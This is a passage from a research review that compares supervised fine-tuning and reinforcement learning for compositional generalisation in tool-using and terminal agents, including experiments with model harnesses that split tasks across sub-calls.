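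Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, come closer to testing composition. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to look up places and do calculations with tools, then changed how the tools worked. RL adapted better than SFT when a single new tool replaced several steps or when a calculation rule changed.

Both methods failed badly when the team reversed the order in which two tools depended on each other. The models often kept to the order they had learned, even though the instructions stated the new one. The reversal lowered accuracy by 28 points after SFT, but by only 8.5 points for the untrained model. Adding disturbances such as renamed tools and unexpected error messages to the SFT data cut the drop to about 10 points. The added examples were not designed around the test, so the improvement is further evidence that a narrow SFT dataset can make a model rigid.

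Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* that SFT supplies individual skills, such as running a test, and RL shapes the habits that coordinate them, such as checking a result before finishing. They measured how well each predicts success on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Habits scored 0.74 after RL, up from 0.64 after SFT, while the presence of individual skills scored about 0.55.

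These results suggest that coordination matters more than having any particular skill, but they are correlations. For instance, an agent that is close to a solution may be more likely to check its work. The comparison also follows models from SFT into RL, with no matched group that received more SFT instead.

### Splitting the task outside the model

A model may not need to learn composition if the software around it handles part of the composition. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied harnesses, the programs that control what text each call to a model receives and what happens to its output. In their preferred harness, a long input stays outside the prompt. The model writes code that opens parts of the input and sends them to other copies of the model, so each copy gets a short, familiar problem. Without further training,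 this raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score on eight sets of long tasks from 30.5 to 46.1, but it lowered the weaker Qwen3-30B's from 22.6 to 15.3. The harness probably helps only if the model can already split a task sensibly.

SFT taught this better than RL. On the same artificial practice tasks, SFT raised the stronger model's average by 12.4 points and RL raised it by 6.8. The SFT solutions followed hints about how to split each kind of task, whereas with RL the model had to find a method by itself.

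The team then chained four tasks so that each answer unlocked the next task. The SFT model solved 97.5% of these tasks individually, which would give about 90% on chains if errors were independent, but it solved only 55% of the chains. Hinting that the model could hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the chain success rate to 47%, while SFT on examples of handing over tasks raised it to 78%.
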